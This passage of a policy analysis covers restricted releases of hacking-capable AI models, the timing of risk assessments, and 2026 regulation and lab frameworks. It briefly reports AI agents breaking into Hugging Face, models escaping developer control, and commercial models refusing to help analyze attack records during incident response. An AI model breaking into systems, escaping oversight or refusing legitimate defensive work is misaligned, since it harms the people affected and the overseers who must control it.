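That robustness comes partly from the model's assumptions. The defender gets the new AI system immediately whether the lab chooses a lead or a public release, so slowing the attacker can't hurt the defender, and the only downside of a lead is the delay. The model also assumes that there is a single defender, so no defender is left without access, and that the attacker can't steal the new system or find another one as good. In reality, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Glasswing began. It was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits and had safeguards,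 but attackers who could get past those safeguards had something better than Opus 4.6 long before the 24 weeks were up.

### A model with substitutes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the possibility that attackers can get a comparable model another way. A spy agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security team may have no such option. Withholding a model could then delay the hospital more than the agency.

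The paper separates sophisticated attackers, casual attackers and the broad population of defenders. Under restriction, a group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of *λ* per year. Its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the model would give the group *q* units of useful ability, releasing it today raises the group's expected ability at that date by

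*q* × e^(−*λt*).

Commey's illustrative annual rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But casual attackers have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers is a reason to release sooner, but casual misuse or the fact that nobody can recall public weights can outweigh it.

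The same approach shows when a lead for selected defenders is worth having. They have to put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the lead lasts *τ* years, the probability that they manage it is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *λ* is now the attackers' rate. With Commey's baseline *μ* of 2.5, which means that deployment takes about five months on average, a 24-week lead succeeds about 58% of the time. If deployment takes two years on average and attackers need only three months to find a substitute, even a one-year lead succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

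In the full model, which adds casual misuse, wider benefits and irreversible losses, giving defenders a lead before releasing the weights narrowly beats releasing them immediately with safeguards. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards come first in 43.6% of them, a lead for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raises the share for permanent control to 32.3%.

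None of these policies quite matches what Anthropic did. In Commey's model, a lead ends with the release of downloadable weights, whereas Anthropic followed Glasswing with Fable 5, a hosted model with safeguards. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, although a strong open-weight release would give both groups a substitute at the same time.

The two papers disagree mainly about what attackers can do while a model's release is restricted. Landolt and colleagues' case for giving defenders a lead is strongest when no comparable model exists elsewhere, as was roughly true for exploit writing in April 2026. As comparable models appear, Commey's questions about who is waiting, and for what, matter more.

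### Objections and replies

Critics of restricted release can point to the defenders it leaves out, such as independent researchers, who competed against vendors that had a better tool. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, although the interval runs from 7% to 80% and part of the fall may have begun earlier. These researchers also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese vendors' code, so some of the benefit reached firms outside the project. Excluded organisations that run Microsoft's and Apple's software also benefit from the fixes if they install them.

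Excluding defenders does more harm during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to Commey, and Hugging Face finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, with access tied to a single incident and reviewed afterwards. Daybreak could serve that purpose, but only for defenders whom OpenAI approves quickly enough.

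Some also complain that outsiders have to take the developer's word. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a "fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withheld details of what it had found. Anthropic replies that it follows the industry's convention of waiting to publish details until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update. This is a good reason to withhold details for a few months, but it doesn't explain why independent researchers could not test the model itself under a confidentiality agreement.

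Selected firms may also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, while rivals such as Fortinet were not. Mosk measured vulnerabilities, not sales, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Anthropic also has an interest in restricting access. Commey points out that a developer earns money and influence from controlling access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, and so may restrict more than society would want. Conversely, a company that gains customers from an open release may ignore the harm to others. The June expansion weakened the complaint about favouritism, but Anthropic still decided who qualified and did not publish the new members' names.

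Sole access to the ability may be the shortest-lived part of the lead. Open-weight models trail the best public ones by only months. Anthropic expected something similar. In a leaked draft about Mythos Preview, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, it warned of coming models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". A short lead can still be useful, since the software sector takes about 63 days on average to fix a flaw, according to a source cited by Landolt and colleagues. But defenders have to use that time to fix flaws as well as find them.

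Patching has been slow outside the large companies. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 97 of those findings, or 6% (Cloud Security Alliance). By November the share was about 12%. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. Landolt and colleagues' results support that change, because writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare more than any other skill in their model.

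Commey recommends tying a lead to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source projects, rather than a date. This would stop a developer from ending the lead while most fixes are unfinished. But it could also prolong the lead long after attackers have found a substitute, when it mainly delays the defenders who were left out. A developer would therefore need to check regularly what open-weight and rival models can do, and widen access once they catch up, even if some patches are late.

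## When laws and company policies require a risk assessment

Project Glasswing and most of the incidents of 2026 involved models or model versions that the public could not use. A rule that requires a risk assessment only at public release would miss many of these cases. Lawmakers could instead require one at restricted release, at first internal use or before training starts.

### Four possible triggers

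An assessment made before training starts is a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. A developer can estimate the new model's abilities from earlier models and the planned amount of computing, and can check whether its own security would protect the model's weights. Anthropic based its decision to delay its next training run on this kind of judgement, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

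A developer can also test a model at set points during training. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests whenever effective compute, a measure of the computing that goes into a model, grew fourfold. A run that grew from 1 unit to 64 would have needed tests at 4, 16 and 64. Because a model could become dangerous between tests, Anthropic set its test thresholds slightly below the level of capability that concerned it.

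Once a developer's staff can use a model, assessors can examine the model itself, though it may still change. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this stage lasts for weeks or months. They warn that rules written for outside customers may miss the risks of internal use.

| Trigger | What there is to assess | Date for Mythos Preview |
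|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Forecast abilities, security plans, planned containment | Before 24 February 2026 |
| Internal use | A working model and the permissions staff give it | 24 February |
| Restricted release | The same, plus partners' access and monitoring | 7 April, or March for the launch partners |
| Public release | The finished model and its public safeguards | Never |

A rule based only on public release would never have required an assessment of Mythos Preview. It would have applied to Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began.

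Rules can also require a risk assessment when a model reaches a capability threshold, as company policies usually do. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, so such a rule still needs a deadline for testing.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count as deployment.

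A restricted release therefore normally triggers the law. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which looks like deployment, whereas AISI used it before release to evaluate it. The launch partners' use in March is harder to classify. If they were mainly evaluating the model, Anthropic had no duty to publish anything until April.

By the day it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. The developer does the assessments itself, under a safety framework that it writes and publishes. The law forbids it to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

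The duties are looser for internal use. In its framework, the company must explain how it reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it secures unreleased weights. The law doesn't define "extensively". The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

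Three months is a long time between filings. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement. If a company files every thirteen weeks, on dates unrelated to its models, the chance that one falls within a given six-week period is 6/13, or about 46%, so state officials could easily learn of such a model no sooner than the public. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

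SB 53 covers only some cyber risks. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step, the kind of misuse that companies' cyber thresholds mostly address.

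Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. So a developer would probably not have to report that a spy agency had quietly copied an unreleased model. Lawmakers chose to narrow the law this way. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft, described in another California State Assembly analysis, would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

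There is little public evidence of how well SB 53 has worked, because the summaries are confidential and the state's first annual report on incidents is not due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is mainly a guide to implementing the law. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs stronger evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that might fully automate AI research. These are large gaps in a system that depends on checking, but the report gives no figure for how many company claims officials have checked. Some contributors to the report have since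 moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the summaries.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups them with SB 53 because all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours and would be overseen by a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

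The EU's AI Act, using terms from product law, defines placing a general-purpose model on the market as "the first making available" of it in the EU. Making a model available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition has no minimum number of customers, so giving a model to a few selected European companies would probably count as placing it on the market.

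The preamble to the Act suggests that these rules do not cover a model while its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether the rules cover an unreleased model that an engineer uses to maintain a commercial product, because that work could be essential to the product.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks from their development, release and use. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. A developer planning a very large training run can know this before the run ends, so the Commission may learn of a model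 well before customers do.

Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and its risks before the model goes on the market. A sample company framework from METR (2025) covers models that a company develops or uses, as well as those it sells, and includes separate reports on the risks of internal use.

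SB 53 does not give California the power to stop a release. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses, but providers do not need the Commission's approval before a release.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic set their triggers

Most large developers also have their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies generally set capability thresholds and state when the company would halt deployment plans, for instance if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready.

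Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. The Critical requirements can therefore apply to a model that OpenAI never releases.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September. A rule that required a confirmed rating could have left Astra under weaker internal controls for 25 days. It is therefore better to trigger internal protections when a company cannot rule out a Critical rating, even if this sometimes causes unnecessary work.

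Outsiders had only two days between the Critical rating and the first release. SB 53 would not have given them more time, because a developer can publish its report on the day of deployment. The rating did not block the release either, because OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are adequate.

In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Its later policy depends more on judgement. Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It aims to have independent outsiders review the reports.

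Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", and describes a review before internal use. It also argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use than through customers' use. If that is right, a policy that requires an assessment only at release would allow the riskier use to begin first. But periodic reports can also come too late for models that Anthropic finishes just after the cut-off date.

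The table shows how these rules apply to three models: one used only by its developer, one given to selected partners, and one released to the public with safeguards.

| Rule | Internal use only | Selected partners | Public, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Confidential summaries of any internal-use assessments | Public report by the day of access, unless partners mainly evaluate or develop the model | Public report by the day of release |
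| EU AI Act and Code | Notification above the computing threshold; usually no model report yet | Model report to the AI Office if the supply is commercial and in the EU | Model report to the AI Office |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards during development at Critical | Safeguards before access at High or Critical | Safeguards before release at High or Critical |
| Anthropic's policy | Periodic Risk Reports | Public discussion if the model is significantly more capable than those in the last report | The same |

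SB 53 may not require a second report when a model moves from partners to the public. It requires a report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and the developer's framework sets the criteria for what is substantial. If only the safeguards change, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a company could argue that it doesn't need a new report because the weights are the same. But safeguards are among the most important things to assess for cyber risk.

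### The proposals of autumn 2026

By early November, Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the bill builds on a framework that covers only the largest developers. To be covered, a company would have to train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

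The government could halt a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order the halt. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

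Because the power covers use as well as release, a judge could in principle stop a developer from using a model it hasn't released. But the department would first have to know about the danger, gather evidence and convince the judge, while an agent can break into a company within hours. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale the bill describes. One of them may still have posed a risk of such damage, because the test concerns future harm.

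California's recommendations would let officials act before going to court. They would also replace companies' own baseline standards with the state's and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the recommendations in a September executive order. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

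Licensed testing organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would stand while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

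None of this is binding until the legislature acts. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

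Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes the earliest trigger. In June, as Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, describes, he had asked for compulsory outside tests before deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he sets out five principles for federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess safety, alignment and security before training a new model and before using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
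- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and the authorities could block a release or deployment that posed unacceptable risks.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have access similar to an employee's.
- **A speed limit.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing.** The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

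These details come from ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has already begun to assess risks when it trains and uses models internally, but its experimental waiting period is only 14 days. The difference matters for outside tests because the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose give evaluators at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, which fits within 60 days but not 14. The wait also would not cover other internal uses, such as fixing bugs in the company's products or running cyber tests, so it could not replace an assessment before internal use.

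Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft bill differ on state laws. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Four weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further "in most areas", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The two positions may be compatible if the draft overrides only a few provisions, but those provisions are fairly central to SB 53.

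OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. They called for shared safety standards and for limits, adjusted over time, on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. These limits would depend on a model's measured ability rather than its stage of release, so they would also require tests before release.

| Proposal | When outsiders would test | Who could stop a model |
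|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | At regular reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| California's recommendations | During training, development and deployment | State officials, at once, with court review afterwards |
| Amodei's essay | On a schedule set by law | The authorities, including before training |

Baker Botts describes Anthropic's draft as one of several competing proposals in Congress. The proposals' chances of passing may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democratic leaders have backed calls for a law, but President Trump, who has opposed strict rules, might resist one (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

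### The case for an earlier trigger, and the objections

Assessing a model before internal use can prevent harm that would occur before release. Thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist, and the model can attack outsiders during a test months before it goes on sale. Early assessment also gives outside evaluators more time. If testing starts shortly before launch, the company has to weigh any worrying result against a date it has already promised to customers.

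The case became stronger in November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause protects the public from misuse, but it can widen the cyber gap if the company keeps improving and using the models internally. A rule that applies only at release would not require an assessment of those models during the pause, however long it lasts.

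One objection to requiring early assessments is that filing one reveals what a company is building. If the filing leaked, rivals could learn which methods work, and thieves could learn which model to steal. SB 53 partly addresses this by restricting who can see the summaries of internal use. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from public documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. This confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the assessment, so regulators need enough expertise to do that for the public.

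Governments often lack the capacity to assess models, as the small budget of the main US testing centre suggests. Earlier assessment would add to their work because there are many more checkpoints than released models. Under California's recommendations, licensed private organisations would do much of this work. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators already feel pressure to stay on good terms with developers. The recommendations therefore suggest that the state consider choosing which evaluators are assigned to each company, and that it could revoke the licences of evaluators who are not independent.

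Requiring an early assessment for every experiment could also be too burdensome. Most checkpoints differ only slightly from their predecessors, and a full cyber evaluation can take weeks. A rule could require a full assessment only when a model is trained with much more computing power than the last one assessed, or when quick tests show a large rise in ability. Either the revenue threshold in SB 53 or the higher spending threshold in Anthropic's framework would exempt small developers, but a small company might still build a model that is very good at hacking.

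An assessment before training can be wrong because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It should therefore be used only for decisions that a forecast can support, such as how secure the computers must be. Regulators should not treat a favourable forecast as permission to release the model months later.

Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. Anthropic, as quoted by StanislavKrym, puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a wait of 60 to 90 days stopped all progress, it would use up between about a sixth and a half of that lead, possibly with each new generation. The actual loss would be smaller because other work could continue. Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing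 the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

This objection is weaker against security requirements than against waiting periods. Theft of a model could erase the lead in a day, so having protections for the weights in place before training helps preserve that lead as well as improve safety.

Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in how any law defines a covered developer, who carries out the tests and when a company has to wait. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and it had promised substantial money to promote its June proposals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot verify the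 training delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and it alone will decide when its security is good enough. *Same Song, New Ticker* also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October.

Ojha replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so Anthropic's lead can't be the original motive. That is evidence that Amodei is sincere, but a sincere proposal can still favour the person who makes it. Lawmakers can judge each provision separately. A rule that applies only to the largest developers raises their costs more than their small rivals'. The parts of Anthropic's draft that override state laws and make a halt difficult to obtain deserve more suspicion because they would benefit large developers directly.

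### What developers should disclose about unreleased models

A software maker mainly needs to know how soon attackers might have a better tool, while a regulator needs to know whether the developer can contain the model it already has.

A developer could give the regulator a confidential notice before wide internal use begins, and update it when a later checkpoint does much better. The notice should identify the checkpoint and state:

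- when internal use will begin, who will have access, and what permissions the model will have on company systems;
- how it performed on cyber tests without safeguards, with the computing budget and number of attempts;
- which outsiders tested it, for how long, and what they could not examine;
- how the company protects the weights, and which incidents or near misses have occurred.

Near misses matter because SB 53's definition of a critical incident leaves out much of what happened in 2026. For example, it excludes a theft that has not yet injured anyone, even though a regulator would want to hear about it early.

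The public notice can be much shorter. The developer could state that it has a model much better at hacking than its best public one, give the size of the gap on a test that others can interpret, and say whether an outside evaluator has confirmed the gap. It would not need to reveal the model's name, design or release date. Before Mythos Preview's announcement, such a notice could have given software makers up to six more weeks to hire reviewers and speed up patching.

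Thieves can learn from even a short public notice that a developer has a model worth stealing. The developer could reasonably delay the notice for a few weeks while it strengthens its security, provided the regulator knows and sets a deadline. Without a deadline, a company with weak security would have a reason never to tell the public about its most capable model.
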